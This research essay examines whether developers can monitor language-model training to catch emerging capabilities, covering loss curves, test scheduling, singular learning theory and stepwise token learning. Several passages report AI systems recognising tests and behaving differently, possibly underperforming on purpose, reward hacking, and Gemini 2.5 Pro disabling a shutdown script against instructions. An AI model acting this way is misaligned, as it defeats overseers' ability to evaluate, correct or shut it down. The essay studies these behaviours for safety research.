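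Almost none of this applies to a developer monitoring its own run for its own benefit, because it has no motive to fool itself. Changes to the training method made in good faith can still distort the record. If a developer changes the data mixture halfway through, the loss may change suddenly for reasons unrelated to a new ability, so the developer needs to log such changes next to the loss curve.

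Kaplan's last objection is more relevant to where to monitor. If companies could not lower pretraining loss, they might take smaller models and train them with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on), and a scoring flaw in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four models that Anthropic post-trained together, the rating for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. The largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

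Whatever the result of that comparison, the approach depends on tests during the stage that pretraining loss cannot cover, when both abilities and unwanted behaviours can develop quickly.

### Scheduling the tests

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, these frameworks usually specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. They also set out how and when the developer will test for these capabilities, and how the results will affect decisions about further development or release.

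Some of these tests are slow. In a threat simulation, novices attempt the core steps of an attack in a harmless form, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. Nobody could do this at every checkpoint. Automated question sets are much easier to repeat, so a sensible schedule runs those often and keeps the human trials for models that do worryingly well on them. ("What monitoring would cost at frontier scale" deals with the expense.)

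Developers can schedule tests by time, computation or stage of development. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods), even if that happened in the middle of a training run. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, define trigger points for lighter evaluations between full assessments, and training compute is one suggested criterion.

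A fourfold rule leaves gaps late in training that are too long for prompt detection. If a run ends on a scheduled test, the previous compute-based test took place a quarter of the way through. A capability that appeared just after that earlier test could go unnoticed for nearly three quarters of the run, unless the calendar rule or something in the loss prompted another test.

Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for their frontier model rules at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, as reported by 机器之心, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan argues that training methods have improved so fast that pretraining loss now reflects capability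 far better than total compute does. A developer could therefore schedule tests by loss, for instance each time it falls by 0.01, and add tests at fixed intervals during reinforcement learning.

Even a well-timed test can underestimate a pretraining checkpoint's capabilities. A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably follow instructions, so it may fail a test of something it could do after a little further training. The table above suggests how large the effect can be, since evaluators could not have predicted the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 from their pretraining loss. Evaluators can reduce the error by briefly post-training a copy of the checkpoint before they test it, but this won't match what months of reinforcement learning will eventually produce.

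Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, so they could examine models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after training, during which a company would not use a new frontier model for capabilities research. This would give the evaluators time to finish, although the model would already exist by then.

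### What the tests can miss

Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, warned in a 2025 call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role policies had given them. A commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" depends on a reliable test for X. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

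Models are also getting better at recognising what a test is for. METR researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations, but a model that recognised a capability evaluation could in principle do badly on it on purpose. Early checkpoints are presumably less able to do this, which is a reason to test them even when a full evaluation will follow.

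Pachocki makes the main concession, saying of the abilities expected between 0.68 and 0.70 that "we may not be testing for them today". Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on the curve makes this problem look worse, because the past record provides no method for choosing the next tests. Evaluators can test more broadly with open-ended tasks or use other models to search for surprising behaviour, and they can use a falling loss to decide when the search is worthwhile. Total loss is not a reliable guide to when to search for a memorized passage or a backdoor, because either can form without changing it noticeably.

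## The case for putting safety effort elsewhere

Someone can accept that networks develop in stages, and that careful measurement would reveal some of them, and still think safety researchers should work on something else. Most of the people quoted below were criticising interpretability or singular learning theory in general, so some of their arguments are much stronger objections to monitoring than others.

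### Behaviours that form after pretraining

Nearly all the evidence on monitoring comes from pretraining, but many of the behaviours that now worry people appear later. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens inside neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) arise mainly during post-training and because of it.

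Reading what the model writes is also an easier way to look for trouble during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, reports that the company's interpretability team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro. Without needing a theory of how structure forms, the team found some awareness of being tested and something they call frustration, with the model writing "My trust in reality is fading".

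The obvious reply is that reinforcement learning is training too, so developers can monitor it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found that an agent learned in stages, though only in a small grid world where it had to find cheese. Two results that Barez and colleagues cite are closer to practice:

- Abahana and colleagues used measurements taken during reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as how far the model had drifted from its starting point, to predict later reward hacking. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their predictor ranks the two correctly about 82% of the time.
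- Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the model's behaviour.

In both cases the researchers had to name the behaviour first, so neither method helps much with unanticipated ones. The argument still seems right about where to look, and it is a good reason to move some monitoring from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It is a weaker reason to give up on monitoring, particularly because models memorize passages and acquire much of their dangerous knowledge in pretraining.

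### What a developer could do with an alarm

Suppose that 40% of the way through pretraining, a monitor signals an abrupt change in the model. The developer could save extra checkpoints, run its existing tests early or read through the affected texts. These steps are fairly cheap and make sense even if nobody can explain the alarm yet. The developer could also pause the run, or return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data. Those steps are expensive, and few developers would take them without knowing what had changed. Going back without changing the data would probably achieve nothing, because models tend to learn the same tokens at similar times in separate runs.

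Barez and colleagues describe the full procedure as a loop. The developer first decides what range of some quantity is acceptable and what to do if the quantity leaves that range, then monitors it at each checkpoint. After intervening, the developer tests the model again, and keeps testing as training continues in case the capability comes back. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole loop at scale.

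Unanticipated capabilities are hard to monitor for because nobody can set an acceptable level for an ability they haven't thought of. They can only set an alarm for when something in the model changes by more than a chosen amount, and a model that is learning normally changes all the time. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the research field. An unexplained alarm has little value by that standard.

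The best reply is that some alarms come with a partial explanation. A monitor that tracks each token's loss can list the tokens whose loss fell. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* groups examples whose losses change together, and the groups correspond to recognizable concepts. If most of the flagged tokens were the final digits of sums, evaluators would know to test arithmetic. An alarm based on total loss, or on a single local learning coefficient for the whole model, provides no such list.

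The list shows where prediction improved, which may be quite different from what the model could do with the new skill. Tracing the change to a component can be even harder. Singh and colleagues, whom Barez and colleagues cite, found in controlled experiments that many attention heads gradually became induction-like and that their combined effect produced the sudden change in the model. A search for one head that changed abruptly would therefore fail.

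Correctly diagnosing a problem doesn't guarantee that the fix will work. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorize more of what remained, and adding one person's information increased memorization of other people's by a factor of about 7.5.

A sceptic can add that developers who know which capabilities they fear don't need to monitor for them, because they can filter the training data instead. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted acquiring the capability after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, although a model without the knowledge might still look it up with a search tool. The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on dangers that nobody thought to filter out.

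The most realistic use of an alarm is probably to decide which checkpoints get the expensive tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alarms there are. If a run produced 300 alarms and each took a researcher half a day to check, the total would be 150 working days, although language models could do a first pass.

### Whether the theory describes real networks

The case for monitoring internal structure relies on singular learning theory. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that people expected too much from the theory, especially as an explanation of why neural networks generalise, or do well on inputs they weren't trained on. Generalisation is puzzling because a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits could fit those images in many ways that would fail on new ones. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000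 points would be expected to fail on new points.

Singular learning theory suggests that learning favours solutions with a low LLC, which one might take to be the simple ones. Skalse objected that a low LLC and a simple function need not go together. The counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that can represent polynomials up to the fourth degree:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

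If the only data point is (1, 1), the simplest answer is f(x) = 1. Skalse argued that this learner would prefer x⁴, because its parameters can vary in more ways without changing the function. Murfet, replying in the comments, was unsure about the LLCs in an earlier version of the example, but agreed that one can build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher LLC. The LLC measures how much more information is needed to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, rather than the length of the function's shortest description.

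Murfet and Skalse ended up agreeing on a good deal. Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how models with so many parameters *can* generalise, but not why neural networks in particular do. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression, and saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse also expected it to be useful there. So this criticism mostly doesn't apply to the part of the theory that matters for monitoring.

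Two other objections apply more directly. Skalse noted that the central results assume unlimited data and a very smooth loss function, which common network designs don't have. Skalse saw little to gain from studying unlimited data, because older theory already explains why models generalise there. The smoothness assumption alone worried Skalse less, but it could cause trouble when combined with the assumption of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later critique, warns that with finite data the approximation errors could be very large for networks with many weights, perhaps growing exponentially with the number of weights. The free-energy formula in "The case for monitoring how internal structure forms" is this kind of approximation, so one shouldn't expect it to predict the step at which a real model will change.

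Skalse was less worried than other critics that real training isn't Bayesian, because gradient descent behaves quite similarly to Bayesian sampling in experiments. But a commenter on the post thought the distinction was much more important than many people realise.

For monitoring, it may not matter much who is right. An LLC estimate could be useful even if the theory explained it badly, provided it changed reliably when something important happened. Tracking the loss on individual tokens doesn't require the theory.

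### Usefulness on present tasks

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early version of the next argument in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie complained that researchers used interpretability mainly to explain things after the fact and that it had shown little predictive value. Segerie thought it would be better to work on each safety goal directly. Two of the hopes Segerie rejects, better prediction of future systems and auditing for deception, are close to what people now hope monitoring will provide.

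Three years later, the complaint about prediction still mostly applies to early warning. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers typically analyse a mechanism in the finished model, work out how to measure it, and then apply the measurement to old checkpoints. A developer can't work in that order during a training run when nobody knows which mechanism is forming.

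The Google DeepMind team make the argument from experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately these tools reconstructed a network's internal activity. The scores improved, but the team felt that after the first six months they had learned little about whether the tools would make networks interpretable. They learned more by testing the tools on concrete tasks, where simpler methods often did better. They now want researchers to choose a "proxy task", one that can be measured on today's models and tracks a real safety goal, and to try the simplest methods first. They also want their work to pay off within about ten years.

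Monitoring research could repeat the mistake made with sparse autoencoders, because a researcher can keep improving the match between a local learning coefficient (LLC) curve and known events without learning whether the curve would have revealed anything new. Much of the evidence also comes from very small models. The team hold projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard because the findings may not carry over to frontier systems, but they would welcome a method from singular learning theory if it "verifiably works".

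A suitable proxy task isn't hard to devise. One group of researchers could secretly alter some of the data and train several models on it. A second group would try to identify what had changed and when, using only the training records, and a third would try to do the same with ordinary tests on the checkpoints. Marks and colleagues have already run a similar exercise, in which teams searched a finished model for a goal that other researchers had hidden in it.

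Finished models are often easy enough to investigate directly. In one of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they could test their explanation without needing to know how the behaviour had developed.

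But direct tests can fail. Anthropic's alignment tests initially found a misalignment rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. This result is the best argument against relying on testing alone, but it gives less support for monitoring training than it seems to, because the researchers corrected the test on the finished model, using a simple method that needed only one pair of contrasting prompts.

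A different reply is that judging research by its near-term uses would rule out the most important discoveries. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to Segerie in 2023 and again in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to say in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) supports Ngo's side by arguing that preventing steam-engine disasters took a scientific understanding of the engines.

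The Google DeepMind team accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. They think curiosity-driven work already attracts too many researchers for its value, because it is enjoyable. Their claim is about what the next researcher should do, so it is compatible with a small monitoring programme that has clear tests of success.

### Faster training as a side effect

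Better measurements of training could also help companies build more capable models sooner. Segerie raised this concern about interpretability in general, and monitoring now has a concrete example. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* used the times at which a small model learned particular tokens to choose the model's training data, and validation loss fell 11% faster. A version that predicted what the model would learn next gave a speedup of about 1.12. If that held in a large run, a 100-day stretch of training would take about 89 days.

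Speeding up training also takes less understanding than judging whether a change is dangerous, because a developer only has to know when the model will learn from a sample and doesn't have to find out what it learned. Better measurement could therefore help capabilities well before it helps safety.

This is not an accidental by-product that researchers could easily avoid. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists both predicting when models will learn specific abilities and improving training among the goals of the same field.

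One reply is that companies have commercial reasons to develop these measurements anyway. Several of the people behind the 11% result work for the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, and safety researchers could not have prevented that result by avoiding the subject. This reduces the harm from safety research, but it also weakens the case for spending safety money on the measurements. That money would do more good if it paid for work that companies have less reason to do, such as finding out whether an alarm can reveal a planted behaviour. Safety researchers could also publish warning methods without recipes for choosing data, although both rely on the same signal and others could work out the recipes.

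### Facts, time, money and values

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could find out how many worrying behaviours have precursors in pretraining, how often people can identify a change from its flagged tokens, and whether LLC estimates detect anything that simpler measurements miss. Good results on the last two questions would probably persuade much of the Google DeepMind team, given what they say about methods that work.

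The disagreement about time is harder to resolve. Barez and colleagues expect developmental interpretability to have its impact in the long term, and rate its ability to scale as low. The Google DeepMind team take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years, so they particularly value work that could be useful by then. But they would want frequent checks against real tasks even if it were 20 years away, so longer timelines alone wouldn't change their minds. The disagreement is also about how science makes progress, and people can cite Newton or many small improvements without persuading each other.

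With money no longer the main constraint, the scarcer resources are experienced researchers and the time of safety staff at the few companies that train frontier models. If those staff monitor pretraining, they have less time for reinforcement learning and for testing finished models.

The capabilities argument is partly about values. Two people could agree that a method speeds up training by 11% and gives a modest chance of catching a dangerous behaviour, and still disagree about whether to publish it. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is a serious danger would want much better evidence of a safety benefit before publishing.

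## Whether tokens are learned gradually or in steps

A developer who records the loss on thousands of individual tokens can notice an event only if some of those losses change unusually fast. If every token improved a little at every checkpoint, each token's loss would look like a noisy copy of the total loss, and no moment would stand out. A smooth total loss is consistent with either gradual or sudden learning of individual tokens, because many sudden drops at different times also average out to a smooth curve.

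### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers, which the network either has or lacks. They called these pieces quanta. Some quanta help with many predictions and others with very few, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss is roughly

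L − L∞ ∝ 1/n^α

where L∞ is the loss it would have after learning everything. This is a power law, the smooth shape that total loss actually follows as models grow. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083. On this account a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its avoidable loss, so it is no surprise that a single quantum doesn't show in the total.

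They then built an artificial problem that works this way, with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the effect in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks, where the fall in the average was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in the median subtask. When they made a task depend on two quanta, its loss fell in two stages, pausing at half a bit after the network had learned one quantum and collapsing when it learned the other.

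However, odd-or-even problems tend to be learned in steps, because knowing only two of the three bits allows no better than a guess. In ordinary text, partial knowledge nearly always helps. For example, a model that can predict only that the next word is a noun already has a lower loss than one that can't. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their account on natural language, and that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

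Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens of natural language in Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as if a single quantum had made the difference. More often it fell at several sizes. They called these tokens "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. But enough small steps can imitate any gradual curve, and Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

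The shape of the total loss cannot show which theory is right either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but in its "Domino" model the network learns them at a steady pace instead of taking longer to learn the rare ones. Both models produce power laws, which differ only in how the exponents for model size and training length are related.

### What real trajectories look like

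An ability can appear abruptly as models get bigger and still develop slowly within each training run, so Pythia's size comparison is also not quite what a monitor needs. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found this with OPT, a family of open models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. They examined six benchmark tasks on which small models failed and models above a critical size succeeded. Across training checkpoints, the models learned these tasks gradually, though the scores were noisy.

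Xia and colleagues took about 100,000 tokens from old books and fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity over the later part of training. They classed the tokens by whether their perplexity fell, rose or stagnated. The stagnant tokens were mostly prepositions, punctuation and the like, which the models had presumably learned early. Only about 60% of tokens fitted any of the three classes, because the perplexity of the rest fluctuated too much. Some tokens whose perplexity rose steadily in the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a rise and then a fall in larger models. The researchers could not find anything these tokens had in common.

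Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, did a similar sorting while they gave a 1-billion-parameter model further training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text:

| Loss over the 15 billion tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

So about a quarter of the tokens account for most of the visible improvement, and the tokens whose loss rose offset part of it. Many of the tokens in the "low" and "high" rows also fluctuated persistently. This makes monitoring harder, because a sudden change in one token's loss is often noise. Since Lin and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every billion tokens, a fall in loss between two checkpoints could have taken the whole interval or a tiny part of it.

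*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) used a much finer record, with 222 checkpoints from each of five runs of a 124-million-parameter model. It tracked a million tokens and found sudden falls and rises in surprisal, many of which recurred in all five runs (discussed further in "Whether rising likelihood precedes a jump in benchmark scores"). Of the 269 tokens that the models forgot most but predicted best in the end, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits, which cuts the probability of the right token to less than a fifth of its previous value, and later recovered.

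This is fairly good evidence that sudden changes happen, but it doesn't show that models usually learn tokens this way. Chang and colleagues considered fitting an S-shaped curve to each trajectory, as earlier work had done for averages over many occurrences of a word. They decided that single-token curves were too unstable for this and used a flexible curve with 25 segments instead.

### Fitting one step to each token

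*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, from June 2026, returns to the S-shape and makes the strongest claim so far for stepwise learning. Its research team fitted the loss on token i at training step a with a sigmoid:

ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢ(after) + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The curve starts on a high plateau, falls, and ends on a low one, ℓᵢ(after). The *learning time* τᵢ is the step at the middle of the fall, the *drop* Δᵢ is the difference between the plateaus, and the *sharpness* λᵢ sets how fast the loss falls. For example, if a token's loss falls from 8 nats to 1, with a learning time of 20,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.01 per step, its loss at step 20,000 is 4.5 nats. The middle 80% of the fall takes about 4.4/λᵢ, or 440 steps.

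The rate at which this loss falls is

(Δᵢλᵢ/4) · sech²(λᵢ(a − τᵢ)/2)

which is a pulse, close to zero except near the learning time. In the example it peaks at 0.0175 nats per step. The area under the pulse is Δᵢ, because the rates have to add up to the whole drop.

The rate at which total loss falls is the average of all the pulses. The team then shifted the pulses to a common centre and found that they had very similar shapes. If one replaces each pulse by the average shape g, and writes p(τ) for the share of tokens with learning time τ, then

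rate of fall in total loss at step a ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ

The team calls p(τ) the learning-time spectrum. When the pulses are short compared with the run, the formula means that total loss falls quickly when the model is learning many tokens and slowly when it is learning few. If the spectrum falls as 1/τ^(1+α), the avoidable loss falls as 1/a^α, which is the same power law as before, with learning times in place of quanta.

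The experiments covered more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and, in separate runs, up to 300 billion tokens. To study the effects of model and dataset size, the team trained 60 models of different sizes on 10 billion tokens each, and trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on different amounts of data. The most important result for monitoring comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the team followed through 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The fitted spectrum for this model had the long tail of a power law, and combining it with the average pulse closely reproduced the rate at which total loss fell. The same reconstruction worked on a 19-million-parameter model with different data and tokenizers, where it accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in that rate.

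The learning times also follow a sensible order. Tokens in books, papers and general web text tended to be learned early, and those in code last. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, and tokens that need a long context were learned later than those predictable from the last few words.

### What the fits can establish

Fitting a sigmoid to a noisy series that ends lower than it began gives a learning time even if the series fell steadily. The best fit will then have a low sharpness and look almost like a straight line over the run. Evidence for steps therefore has to come from the widths of the falls or from a comparison with other curves. The team rejects the idea that single tokens follow power laws after looking at representative trajectories, but does not report how well a power law or a straight line would fit the rest. It also shows 50 raw trajectories spread over the whole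 run, and most have a visible drop, but it picked them for their strong signal.

The good match with total loss does little to show whether tokens are learned gradually or in steps. As long as the fitted curves are not systematically too high or too low, their average will be close to the real average whatever shape the individual trajectories have. The pulses also look similar partly because they are derivatives of sigmoids, which all have the same bell-like form and differ only in height and width.

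The median drop in the 1.5-billion-parameter run was about 0.8. If that is in nats, as is usual, the probability of the right token slightly more than doubled. The drop from 8 nats to 1 in the example is far larger, so most of the fitted events are modest improvements rather than sudden shifts to predicting the token correctly. Whether a drop counts as sudden also depends on the scale of the time axis. A drop that lasts from step 1,000 to step 3,000 takes up 1% of a 200,000-step run, but by the end of it the model has had three times as much training as at the start.

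Researchers could test much of this by fitting several kinds of curve to half of the checkpoints and seeing which best predicts the other half. The team has published a million of its trajectories, so outsiders could do this without training a model.

The steps are clearest in the team's artificial data, where a small model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 23 possible answers. Its loss on most answers stayed near the level of guessing, then fell within a short interval and ended close to zero. The loss on longer expressions fell later. But each problem has exactly one right answer, and the team measured the loss only on that answer, so the setting is more like the odd-or-even task than like prose.

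**Fitting needs the whole trajectory.** To place the middle of a fall, one has to know where it ends. Early in the fall the sigmoid is approximately

ℓᵢ(before) − Δᵢ · e^(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))

and doubling the drop while moving the learning time later by 0.69/λᵢ leaves this expression unchanged. With the numbers from the example, a token heading for a drop of 7 nats at step 20,000 looks at first just like one heading for a drop of 14 nats at step 20,069, or 3.5 nats at step 19,931. A developer could see that something had begun but not how big it would be. The published spectrum is accordingly a retrospective description of a run. Raising an alarm during one is a different problem, which "Detecting a transition while training is still running" takes up.

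**A lower loss on a token does not necessarily mean that the model has a new mechanism.** Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same loss on a token at two different times by different means, such as first knowing that the word is common and later following the argument. A token can also have a fitted learning time even if the model never learns it. They examined 122 tokens that were improbable given the previous four tokens but had some of the earliest fitted learning times. For 96% of these, the loss was never more than 5% better than random guessing. The model made a small early gain on them, and that gain set their learning time because no larger one followed.

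The mechanism may also develop before the step. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built up useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. In explaining the spectrum, the Xiaohongshu-led team similarly assumes that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned the last of the regularities needed to predict it. On that view, a drop shows when the model learned the last regularity and may reveal nothing about the others.

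### What the reweighting experiment adds

The 11% speedup described under "The case for putting safety effort elsewhere" came from choosing training data by learning time. The team trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate data. It then scored each text by the share of its tokens that the reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and sorted the texts into ten groups. Finally, it resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring texts and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

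The speedup is good evidence that learning times contain usable information. It is weaker evidence that tokens are learned in steps, because simply measuring how much each text's loss fell between training steps 2,000 and 3,800 might have picked out much the same texts. In a second version, which worked about as well, the team forecast each text's loss with a power law, a smooth curve. A text contains many tokens, so its loss could fall smoothly even if each token is learned in a step, but this version didn't depend on stepwise learning.

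In further experiments on the arithmetic data, the team resumed training at three points and shifted 10% of the sampling towards problems that the model was about to learn. The model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain late in training. The falls in loss happened earlier but did not become sharper. The order of learning was fairly stable when the mix of easy and hard problems changed, with a correlation of 0.87 between two runs, although the exact position of the later problems varied more. A developer might therefore use one run to roughly predict the order in another, and check any token that is learned far out of order.

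### Breakthroughs hidden within one token

Even the losses on every token could miss an event, since predicting one token may draw on several skills. If a model gets better at one skill and temporarily worse at another, the token's loss may not change. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* tries to separate such effects by splitting the change in each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

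If the weights change from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on token x is approximately

Σ over directions b of (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a small correction for curvature. Say the weights move 0.2 along direction A, where the token's loss has a slope of −2, and 0.1 along direction B, where it has a slope of +4. The contributions are −0.4 and +0.4. The token's loss hasn't changed, but the model has learned something along A. Adding up the contributions over training gives each token a separate curve for every direction. The researchers then group the tokens whose curves for a given direction have similar shapes.

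A model with millions of weights can move in millions of directions, so the choice of directions matters. At successive checkpoints, the researchers add to their set the direction in which the loss surface curves most strongly, leaving out what earlier directions already cover. They discard directions along which the average loss rose over the run, since these mostly reflect the weights swinging back and forth.

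One experiment used a 9-million-parameter model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer (hundreds, tens and so on), but did not separate the tokens that involved carrying a 1. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, 97% of the tokens in the best group did.

That comparison somewhat favours the new method, which forms separate groups for each of up to 50 directions and so has many more chances to produce a pure group. But an older method that split the loss among 50 individual weights reached only 79%, so the number of chances can't fully explain the difference. Surprisingly, random directions did nearly as well as the new method, at 90%, though their best group contained a smaller share of all carries.

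The researchers also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that their curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the total loss has levelled off. They found none among the groups based on ordinary loss and 35.5% among those based on their chosen directions. Every curve bends most sharply somewhere, so this definition has a weakness like that of the sigmoid, and the 35.5% is not a count of sudden events. The random directions gave only 3.1%, which suggests that the late bends belong to particular directions and are not just noise.

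The method found groups with recognizable grammar when applied to a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In another case, two groups moved in opposite directions along the same axis. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list. A model that starts to expect the first construction will temporarily do worse on the second.

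In the Wikipedia model, groups based on ordinary per-token loss had breakthroughs only very early in training, whereas the sigmoid study reports steps throughout. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Wikipedia model saw about 115 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the 300 billion in the sigmoid study, and averaging over a group blurs steps that occur at slightly different times for different tokens. If the Wikipedia result did carry over to large models, a developer would need to record not only each token's loss but also the slope of that loss along many directions, which takes much more computation and requires frequent checkpoints. The method also needs data from the whole run to select which directions to keep, so a developer could not yet use it in this form while a model is training.

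## What susceptibilities and learning coefficients add to the loss

The losses discussed so far measure how well a model predicts with its current weights. Singular learning theory provides two measurements of how the loss responds to small changes in those weights, which could differ between two checkpoints that predict equally well. The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarizes this response in one number, for a whole model or for one of its components. A susceptibility links one component to one token. Estimating either requires sampling many nearby settings of the weights, which takes far more computation than calculating the loss.

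### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is lowest at w = 0. If the loss rises as w², the weights that keep it within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. If it rises as w⁴, the interval is longer, 2ε^(1/4). When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the w² interval shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, but the w⁴ interval shrinks only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2.

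With more weights the interval becomes a volume V(ε), and for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The exact law can include a logarithmic factor, which doesn't change λ.) So λ is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and 0 for a weight that has no effect. It is not simply a count of weights. If the loss is (u + v)², one can raise u and lower v by the same amount and nothing changes, so λ is ½, as if the model had one weight. A model with d weights that the data pin down completely has λ = d/2. This is why researchers read the LLC as effective complexity: it is higher when there are more independent ways to damage the model with a small change.

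Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an estimator that replaces the volume with random samples. Starting from the checkpoint's weights w*, one draws nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

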